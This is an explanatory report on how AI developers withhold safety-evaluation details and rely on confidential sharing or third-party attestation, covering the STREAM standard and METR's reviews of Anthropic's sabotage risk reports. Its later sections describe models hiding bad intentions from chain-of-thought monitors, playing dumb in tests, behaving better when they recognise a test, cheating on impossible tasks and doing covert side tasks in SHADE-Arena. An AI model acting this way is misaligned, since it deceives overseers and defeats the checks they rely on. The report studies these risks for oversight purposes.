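# Confidential sharing and third-party attestation of withheld AI safety evaluation details

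## What evaluation reports withhold, and who can be shown it instead

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish much of what they find. In these tests, called safety evaluations, evaluators give the model a set of tasks, grade its output and treat the score as evidence about a risk, such as the model helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The results usually appear in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which the developer releases with the model. Some developers also write risk reports, which use a wider body of evidence to argue how much danger their models pose.

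Developers leave some details out of evaluation reports through haste or oversight, and others on purpose, because the details are dangerous or commercially valuable, or because publishing them would spoil the test. They can still show the deliberately withheld details to a government office or an outside expert, for example. How much that should reassure everyone else depends a good deal on which details are withheld.

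### What a test result depends on

The number of test items (the individual questions or problems in an evaluation) matters as well as their content, because a percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how many items it is based on. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. With 1,000 questions and the same 83% score, the interval would shrink to about 81% to 85%.

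Readers also need to know how answers were graded. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a rubric, a written scheme for awarding marks, and a grader to apply it. The grader is often another AI model, which may repeat the same mistake across hundreds of answers. The answer format also affects scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one to make it harder, so its scores can no longer be compared directly with the published ones.

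Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has a simulated network called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model that UK AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A report that the models failed with a smaller number of tokens would have been true but misleading.

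The number of tries has a similar effect. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 10% and ten tries, that is 65%, so "10%" and "65%" can describe the same model on the same task. Elicitation can also inflate a score. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), government institutes from ten jurisdictions advise evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of the test and report results only from the items they kept aside.

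To interpret a score, readers also need to know the exact version of the model, who ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. Who ran it matters because different hosting companies can serve the same model with noticeably different abilities. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful output. A low score with safeguards on may mean only that the model refused to answer, while a high score without them may reflect far more ability than an ordinary user could get from the model.

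*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported a December 2026 result in which the OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 runs against a simulated corporate network. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute had disabled the cyber safeguards. The results therefore do not show how the model performs in public use, and a reader who missed that detail would badly misjudge the product on sale.

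### Four reasons to withhold

An information hazard is harm that could follow from publishing true information. To test whether a model can help make a weapon, evaluators need questions and model answers that may explain how to make one. ISED advises evaluators to keep such datasets from the public and instead describe how they built and checked them, possibly with synthetic examples. The hazard plausibly justifies withholding the questions, the model's answers and any detailed account of how an attack would proceed, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding the number of questions, the graders' qualifications or the margin of error.

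The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, made a similar division for biology tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Its public tier contains the general method, a sample question without the hazardous words, headline findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and in-depth methods go only to trusted networks. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they did elicitation, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put it in the trusted tier. The public therefore lacks one of the details needed to interpret a low score.

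The Forum also allows the disclosure tier to depend on an evaluation's result. Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. Some experts want more openness than usual about the evidence for a claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This approach is reasonable, but it gives the public the least information when a model is found to be dangerous.

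Companies may withhold other details for commercial reasons. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists computing power, training data and training dates among the facts that companies may regard as sensitive, because rivals could infer costs, abilities and release plans from them. Elicitation methods and privately built tests can also be commercially sensitive, and trade secret law is broad enough to protect much more. But a competitor gains little from learning that safeguards were off during a test. Competition is also not always the concern. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data could expose copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

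Security reasons for withholding apply to any detail that would help someone attack the developer or its model. If testers find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards, publishing the prompts would let attackers use them. A precise description of how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would help a thief copy them. Belfield suggests that the company tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government what the protections are. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of details about a model's flaw once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

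Publishing a test can also make its scores unreliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability being tested. Evaluators call this contamination. Defense One (2026) described a voluntary programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on "blind" data not intended for training. Withholding a few questions may not be enough, because developers can generate new training material from the ones they have seen. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion. Contamination is a good reason to keep questions and answers off the internet, but not to hide how many there were or how evaluators graded them. It is also a weak reason to refuse the questions and answers to a reviewer who can keep them safe.

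### Three substitutes for publication

A developer redacts a passage by removing it from the published version of a document that exists in full elsewhere. Someone outside the company can still see the passage in three ways, which differ mainly in what the public learns as a result.

| Substitute | Who receives the withheld material | What the developer hands over | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
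| Confidential report to government | A regulator or a government testing institute | The full document, or a confidential annex with the missing parts | Possibly nothing, not even notice that the report exists |
| Access for a vetted reviewer | An outside person or body under agreed terms | The unredacted document, and sometimes test logs, interviews with staff or use of the model | Whatever the terms allow the reviewer to publish |
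| Public attestation | A third party, which may be a government body or a vetted reviewer | Enough material to support the statement | The third party's own statement about material the reader has not seen |

Unlike ordinary readers, a government that receives a confidential report may be able to ask for more information, prepare its defences or, where the law allows, stop a release. This may make the public safer without telling them anything new. A vetted reviewer usually lacks such powers but may have more time and expertise, and can tell the developer that an argument is weak before it is published. The reviewer's contract determines whether anyone else hears of the criticism.

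An attestation therefore supplements private access, since a third party must see the withheld material before it can say anything about it. McCaslin and colleagues make such statements a condition of leaving out sensitive details in their proposed reporting standard. A third party can attest simply that it has read the omitted section, but this gives readers some reason to believe the published conclusion only if the third party adds that the section does not weaken it. Readers also need to know who is making the statement. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters more when nobody else can look at the evidence.

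Confidential details can also pass from evaluators to developers. When an outside body finds a jailbreak in testing, the developer needs the details to fix it. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments, and developers.

### The Seoul commitments and later guidance

Companies accepted a version of this bargain at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

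In paragraph VII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, including risk assessment, except where openness would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. But they also agreed that trusted actors, such as their home governments or an appointed body, should receive the finer details that they keep from the public, "as appropriate". The paragraph has the same wording in AGORA's archive copy and in Belfield's quotation.

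The companies thus accepted that some outsiders should see what they withhold from the public. But the promise is voluntary, and each company weighs harm against benefit for itself. A "home government" is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. UK AISI could therefore receive their material only as some other kind of trusted actor, a term the signatories did not define. They also did not promise to mark what they leave out or to name the recipient, and the paragraph does not require the recipient to publish a view. In paragraph VIII they did agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. Readers could learn from this that a review took place, but not what the reviewer thought.

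Later official guidance is also voluntary but more specific. ISED presumes openness and asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainties and limits, and any conflict of interest. Its list of things to withhold includes only hazardous datasets, findings from adversarial testing and test sets at risk of contamination, and does not mention commercial secrecy.

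The American draft, unlike the Canadian list, supports a developer that wants to keep its prompting method secret for purely commercial reasons. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft for a future standard, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) recommend that public documents omit proprietary information, and they expect those documents to be less complete than the ones regulators receive. They recognise that information useful to one reader may be something another party wants to protect, and they leave each organisation to resolve the conflict according to its own objectives. Evaluation is an optional field in their basic template for documenting a model, although more specialised versions can make it compulsory.

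### Five questions about a withheld result

The same five questions apply to every arrangement of this kind. Each asks what a reader outside it can check, using the public document and anything a third party has published. An invented extract from a model report shows how they differ:

> We asked the model questions about faults in laboratory work with [REDACTED]. It answered 38% correctly, compared with 52% for specialist virologists. [REDACTED: prompting method, two paragraphs.] We conclude that the model would not give a novice meaningful help.

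Suppose the full version includes the number of questions (150) and the model's score when the testers allowed it ten tries at each question (62%).

1. *Is the withholding marked?* Only in part. The brackets tell a reader that the name of the pathogen and the prompting method are missing. Nothing on the page reveals that the number of questions and the ten-try score are missing too, and a reader has no way of spotting an omission that leaves no trace.

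2. *Is the public version faithful to the full one?* Every published sentence also stands in the full version, yet the missing 62% is higher than the specialists' score. That figure is material, meaning that it could change a reader's conclusion about the risk, so the public version is not faithful. To discover this, someone has to read both versions, and the public hears of it only if that person may speak.

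3. *Were the tests run as described?* The full version may be wrong as well. Suppose that the testers left the safeguards on by mistake during the single-try run, and that the model refused 30 of the 150 questions, which the graders marked as errors. Its 57 correct answers then came from 120 questions, a rate of 47.5%. A reviewer who compares the two documents will miss this. Finding it takes the test logs, or a place in the room during the test.

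4. *Do they support the conclusion?* The conclusion is about novices, but the comparison is with specialists. If untrained people score 10% on their own, a model that scores 38% might help them a great deal. Any careful reader can raise this objection from the public text, redactions and all, though the developer's answer to it may lie in the withheld part.

5. *Can an outsider repeat them?* That would take the questions, the rubric, the prompting method and the same version of the model with its safeguards in the same state. The extract supplies none of these. A vetted reviewer who received them all could run the test again. Another laboratory could write its own questions, and a similar score would lend the original some support, but a different score might mean only that the questions were easier or harder.

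## How the STREAM reporting standard treats withheld details

The invented extract left out the number of questions and the ten-try score, but readers couldn't have known this because it came with no list of what a complete report contains. McCaslin and colleagues published such a list in August 2025, called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). It includes a rule for details that a developer considers too sensitive to publish.

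The eight authors include staff of GovAI, a research institute on AI policy; METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests; and Stanford University. They started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight. Each of the three lead authors drafted a version. They merged the drafts, then took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or dropped criteria that experts thought might require disclosing sensitive information. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, to see whether their results would be similar.

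### What a complete report contains

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, who or what graded the answers |
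| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards in force, the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores with margins of error, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, the time the safety team had before release |

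Each STREAM criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report earns 1 point ("satisfied") if it meets the minimum and all or most of the further requirements, 0.5 ("partially satisfied") if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it does not meet the minimum. Under STREAM, a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently only if it satisfies every criterion.

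The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) about chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out studies that measure how much an AI model helps human volunteers, although the paper gives some preliminary advice on those. Graders look only at the model report, so a report gets no credit for human experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper. This rule is meant to let readers find the evidence in one place, which is sensible, but it also matters for attestations.

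### The attestation rule

A developer might have a prompting method that it does not want to publish. Under STREAM it can leave the method out of its model report and lose no credit, provided that it takes these steps:

1. It gives the method to an independent party, such as a government AI institute.
2. It confirms in the model report that it has shared this specific information. A general remark that the company works with outside experts would not do.
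3. The independent party provides "an attestation relevant to this information", and the developer includes the statement in the model report.

A grader then treats the missing detail as if the developer had published it.

The rule covers commercial secrets as well as hazards, because McCaslin and colleagues did not want to make companies publish anything that could threaten national security, reveal proprietary methods or otherwise be unsuitable for the public. The developer decides which details qualify, and the third party does not have to agree that they needed withholding. METR does consider whether withholding was needed when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

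Two STREAM criteria, both in the elicitation group, include an explicit note about sharing details with a third party. The first covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Developers may omit methods that would help attackers, as long as at least one third party has them. The note does not mention a statement from that third party, so a careful grader would have to apply the general rule. The second covers the elicitation methods themselves. Developers should publish all non-sensitive details, and if only sensitive details could prove that the work was rigorous, a third party should attest that it was. For anything else, developers may use an attestation when they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest.

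That note on rigour is the only place where the paper specifies what an attestation should cover. The paper offers no standard wording for attestations, and its fill-in template has no field for them. Its closest example is a sample passage from an imaginary company's report. The company mentions internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it cannot describe, then adds that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk category. This statement comes from the company, which does not name the experts, so readers have only the company's word that they agreed.

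### A redacted test item

Several STREAM criteria let a developer redact part of the material they cover without any attestation. This material includes the instructions for an AI grader, the account of disagreements inside the company and, most usefully, the sample question. A developer may redact major parts of the question if what remains still shows how complex the task is.

The paper's example is a question from an imaginary test on modifying biological agents. The model must write a detailed protocol for enhancing a characteristic of a pathogen by genetic modification, but both the characteristic and the pathogen are blacked out. The answer must cover genetic targets, step-by-step laboratory procedures, safety during the work and a way to verify the result, assuming a high-containment laboratory with standard equipment. In the sample answer, one marker replaces four protocol steps of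 about 600 words, and another replaces three containment procedures of about 450 words. According to a note, the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty.

A reader can tell from this that the test demands long written plans, so a high score could not come from guessing among multiple-choice options or recalling single facts. The assumed laboratory suggests that the test measures help for well-equipped people more than for novices with little equipment. The question is of about average difficulty, so the developer has not picked an unusually easy or hard one. The reader cannot judge whether the answer would work or whether the grader was right to give it a high mark. It is also not obvious why the containment procedures had to be withheld, since they describe how to keep people safe.

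### Three withheld items, scored

Suppose a developer runs an open-ended test, grades it with an AI model and compares the scores with those of human experts. Of STREAM's 28 criteria, 23 apply, because three are only for human graders and two are only for tests without a human comparison. Twenty of the 23 involve nothing sensitive, and the developer's report satisfies 12 of these, partially satisfies four and fails four, for 14 points. The developer withholds something under each of the other three.

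| Criterion | What the report gives | What the developer withholds | Points without attestation | Points with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | A note that the withheld question is of average difficulty | The whole question and answer | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Which safeguards were on, and that testers tried to bypass them | How they tried, and how much effort they made | 0.5 | 1 |
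| Elicitation methods | A brief account of prompting, sampling and tools | The prompts, how testers designed them, and the limits on tokens and time | 0.5 | 1 |
| The 20 other criteria | As above | Nothing | 14 | 14 |
| Total | | | 15 of 23 (65%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The paper gives no formula for a total, so the sums and percentages are only a convenience. Dividing by 28 would wrongly penalise the developer for not describing human graders it never used.

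If the third party's statement covered only the elicitation methods, the developer would gain half a point, because the rule applies to each detail separately. If the developer had printed a redacted question like the one in the paper, it could have earned that point without attestation. With all three details attested, it scores 17, the same as if it had published everything. Graders may add a comment to each grade, and they would need to, because the number alone does not show whether a detail is public or has been seen by only one institute.

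### Three real reports, graded

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June, before STREAM existed. The sample was small, and it made the industry's reporting look better than it was, because these were among the most detailed reports available and some other companies had published nothing comparable.

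For most tests, two of the three authors graded independently and then settled disagreements with the third, occasionally by majority vote. One author did the first grading of the Gemini report. The authors sent their draft judgements to the companies and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, apparently by merging the alternatives for human and AI graders and for tests with and without a human comparison. Sixteen of the criteria were partially satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. But no report came close to meeting all 16 on a single test. For o3, OpenAI at least partially met 11 criteria on a test about laboratory protocols and eight on a test of long-form biological questions. The highest count for any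 test was 11 in the Claude report and five in the Gemini report. Between 19 and 23 criteria applied to each of these tests.

Many of the gaps were unrelated to secrecy. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. These scores considerably change how the model's results should be interpreted, and Google DeepMind could have included them without revealing anything confidential.

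The answer format made a similar difference to OpenAI's results. On a virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. After the o3 report came out, the test's designers, SecureBio, recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader of its report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

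All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. The paper singles out sample questions, full details of elicitation and a clear statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for facts or planning.

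Sample questions and elicitation details are also what developers have most reason to withhold. Reed and colleagues would have counted a withheld detail as reported if the company gave sensitivity as the reason and supplied an attestation. They mention no report that did this, and no attestation can have filled either gap, because no report earned even partial credit on these two criteria. The companies may well have shown the material to someone, since Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many evaluation details with government institutes. But the model reports lacked a public statement linking that private access to a particular omission.

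### Uptake since then

This appears to be the only published grading of model reports against STREAM, and the reports it covers date from spring 2025. Reed and colleagues called for more gradings, partly because they thought reporting was becoming more detailed. There is little sign that companies have adopted the standard. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes STREAM as something its researchers "proposed". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) all cite it, which shows that other researchers know of it but not that developers use it.

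SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors worked, tests models for developers before release and has published some of its findings itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. The full scores and methods are on SecureBio's website. This gives readers much more information than an attestation would, and SecureBio controls the wording. But OpenAI would earn STREAM credit for these details only by repeating them in its own model report.

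### Where the rule is weak

STREAM grades the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can comply even if its tests or its judgement of the risk are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the grades directly to decide whether a model is safe. A developer can earn full credit for admitting that it never checked its AI grader against human experts and briefly explaining why. A developer can also earn full credit for reporting that its safety team had two days to consider the results.

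This seems right for published details, because a reader who learns that nobody checked the grader can discount the score. It works much less well for withheld details. Readers cannot judge secret elicitation methods, so unless the third party judges them, nobody outside the company does.

The general rule does not make the third party judge anything. Two invented statements about the same prompting method show how much room it leaves:

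- "We have received details of the elicitation methods used in this test."
- "We read the prompts and the logs of 40 runs. The methods were as strong as our own, and we do not expect better prompting to raise the score by more than five points."

Both statements are relevant to the withheld information, so read literally, the standard gives them the same credit. STREAM's note about rigour partly addresses this problem. Reed and colleagues go a little further and suggest that the third party verify that the elicitation followed best practices, then attest to this publicly. A grader who required this would reject the first statement. But the suggestion covers only elicitation, and neither paper specifies what a third party should say about other withheld details, such as a test question.

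To prevent superficial compliance, STREAM replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with specific ones about the question-writers' experience and independent checks of the answer key. It lacks similarly specific questions for attestations, but could add questions about what the third party read, whether it checked the claims, and whether the developer paid it. STREAM describes its current version as a starting point, so a later one may include them.

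The rule gives developers a reason to mark what they withhold, since they can claim credit for a missing detail only if they mention it. But an omission that nobody notices may not affect the grade. Some items are required only "where applicable", and the authors accept that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. One such item is the number of questions that a model refused to answer. In the invented extract, the grade could have been the same if the developer had left out the 30 refusals that lowered the model's score.

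STREAM would have handled the missing 62% better. To meet every item on its model performance list, a developer has to confirm whether it has published the most worrying score from any version of the test. This helps readers judge whether the public version is faithful to the full one, but a developer can skip an item and still earn full credit if it supplies most of the others. A false answer would also go undetected unless someone compared the report with the test records, which the attestation rule does not require.

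Even a report with perfect grades may not let an outsider repeat the tests because, as McCaslin and colleagues concede, some results depend on private versions of a model, private test questions or private software built around the model. An attestation gives one third party access to some of this material, but STREAM's attestation rule does not require that party to rerun the tests.

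## METR's reviews of Anthropic's unredacted risk reports

In October 2025, the month Reed and colleagues published their grades, Anthropic released a risk report with some passages removed. A 22-page review by METR accompanied the report. METR had read the removed passages and publicly disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning.

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It is known for estimating the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, and it assessed four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

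| Review published | Subject | What METR received | METR's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted text, an internal review, test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Risk low, some reasoning overconfident |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted text, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible, several supporting claims weak |
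| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February 2026 risk report | A private supplement with survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August 2026 risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Risk low, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |

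### The pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, and so contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose or poison its successors' training data. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy.

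The argument relied on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic thought the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the draft and the proposed redactions on 20 August. Anthropic also gave METR a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and internal evidence that the model had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR could talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model.

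METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors (automated systems that watch for bad behaviour), what the company had seen of a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and how it had calculated the increase in computing power between models. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

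METR's review of the fifth subject uncovered a mistake. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for revealing bad intentions there, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

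METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could have learned to keep quiet about bad goals without reasoning about concealment, and Anthropic's tests might have missed this. The objection slightly reduced METR's confidence. METR counts an issue as significant if it makes a claim meaningfully more uncertain without affecting the report's key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points between the two versions, but readers can't see which objections METR dropped, or why.

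### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who reads every word of a risk report may still miss something that the company knows and did not write down. METR therefore drew up a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR calls this an assurance checklist and had used a similar one in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In the pilot, the assumptions included the following:

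- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's danger thresholds.
- Anthropic had told METR about any surprising feature that would substantially affect the model's dangerous abilities.
- Training had not directly rewarded the model for a chain of thought that humans would approve of.
- At no point in training had anyone seen the model play dumb in tests, and the monitoring was good enough to expect that someone would have noticed.
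- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

The checklist makes it harder for a company to mislead by omission. A company can excuse leaving an awkward fact out of a report by saying it had no room, but if it confirms an assumption that the fact contradicts, it has made a false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

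The public could read the questions on the checklist, but METR could say only that Anthropic had completed it, without revealing which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. METR indirectly revealed one answer when it mentioned in an objection that training had, to a limited extent, discouraged the model from revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Anthropic later addressed the subject in the model report for Claude Haiku 4.5. The public saw even less of the checklist in the GPT-5 evaluation. Lucas Sato, answering a question about METR's report, said that METR had redacted details and specific wording of the checklist itself, but that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

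METR had difficulty checking the answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. One interview is very weak evidence about a company of that size. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power and had to take many other claims in good faith, so a company determined to deceive it could probably have done so.

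### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions and to apply four tests, which METR used again when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses that report as it stood on 11 February, and an updated review with the same title assesses a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

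| Test | What METR considers | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The kind and amount of information removed | Small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Stated justification | Whether the published reason fits the content | It does | It mostly does, but METR would change one label |
| Balance | Whether the company's interest in secrecy is reasonable against the public's interest in openness | Reasonable | Reasonable, though part of one passage could be public |
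| Materiality | Whether the redactions matter to METR's disagreements | Two redacted subjects mattered to its assessment | Little influence on its conclusions |

For the *scope* test, METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the pilot at the place where it occurred. METR could confirm this because it had both the redacted and unredacted versions. In the Opus 4.6 report, each of the five redactions had a footnote.

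The *justification* test showed that short labels can be slightly wrong. Anthropic attributed four of the Opus 4.6 redactions to "intellectual property protection". METR broadly accepted this, but noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". These corrections matter because the label is nearly all that a reader has. "Public safety" suggests information that could help a person hurt others, while "operational security" suggests a weakness in the company's own defences, which a reader worried about sabotage might want to know about.

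On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that some information from one passage, which it did not identify, could be published with little downside. METR repeated this remark in its March review, after Anthropic had revised its report.

In the pilot, METR's advice led Anthropic to disclose more. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its account of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended summarizing this material because both subjects were important to its own view. The final report therefore stated that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" and some details about Opus 4.1. Effective compute is the amount of computation a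 developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its methods. The estimate stayed secret, but readers learned what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, which they could not have learned from a redaction mark alone.

The same two subjects expose a weakness in the materiality test. As written, a redaction is material only if it bears on one of the reviewer's disagreements. But METR relied on redacted information when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low. A reviewer who applied the test literally could have reported that nothing material was missing, although readers could not see the evidence for one of the main conclusions. METR avoided this by saying which redactions mattered to its assessment as a whole.

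### Objections settled in private

For Opus 4.6, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on two main points. It suspected that the model could often recognise a test and behave better than usual, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. It also thought that Anthropic had done little to show what the model could not do.

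METR labelled some of its smaller objections "issue resolved by private correspondence". The February review has three of these, and readers learn a different amount from each:

- Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR had wanted an analysis of the reason. Anthropic gave it some information about the cause and METR withdrew the objection, but the public did not learn the cause.
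- METR wanted to know whether the model wrote down its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally did, and METR published the answer.
- Anthropic had dismissed the results of a test on rare, deliberate failures because the model had not shown its full ability. METR thought it should give the score anyway. Anthropic told METR privately that performance was low and then added information to its March revision, so METR removed the issue altogether.

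METR also downgraded a more serious objection, from significant to minor, after Anthropic shared private information. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, but METR thought its published account of the scan was inadequate. Anthropic sent METR further results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff had then given a basic check. METR published the 4% figure.

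None of this correspondence went through the four redaction tests. METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave each piece of private information out of the report. The tests therefore cover text that Anthropic wrote into the full report and then removed, but not facts that it mentioned only in messages. A company that wanted fewer redactions could write a less detailed full report and answer the reviewer's questions separately. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but readers could not easily tell if it had.

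The private exchange also raised doubts about a published result from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide it. But anyone who read even the unredacted report without METR's review would have accepted the result as reported.

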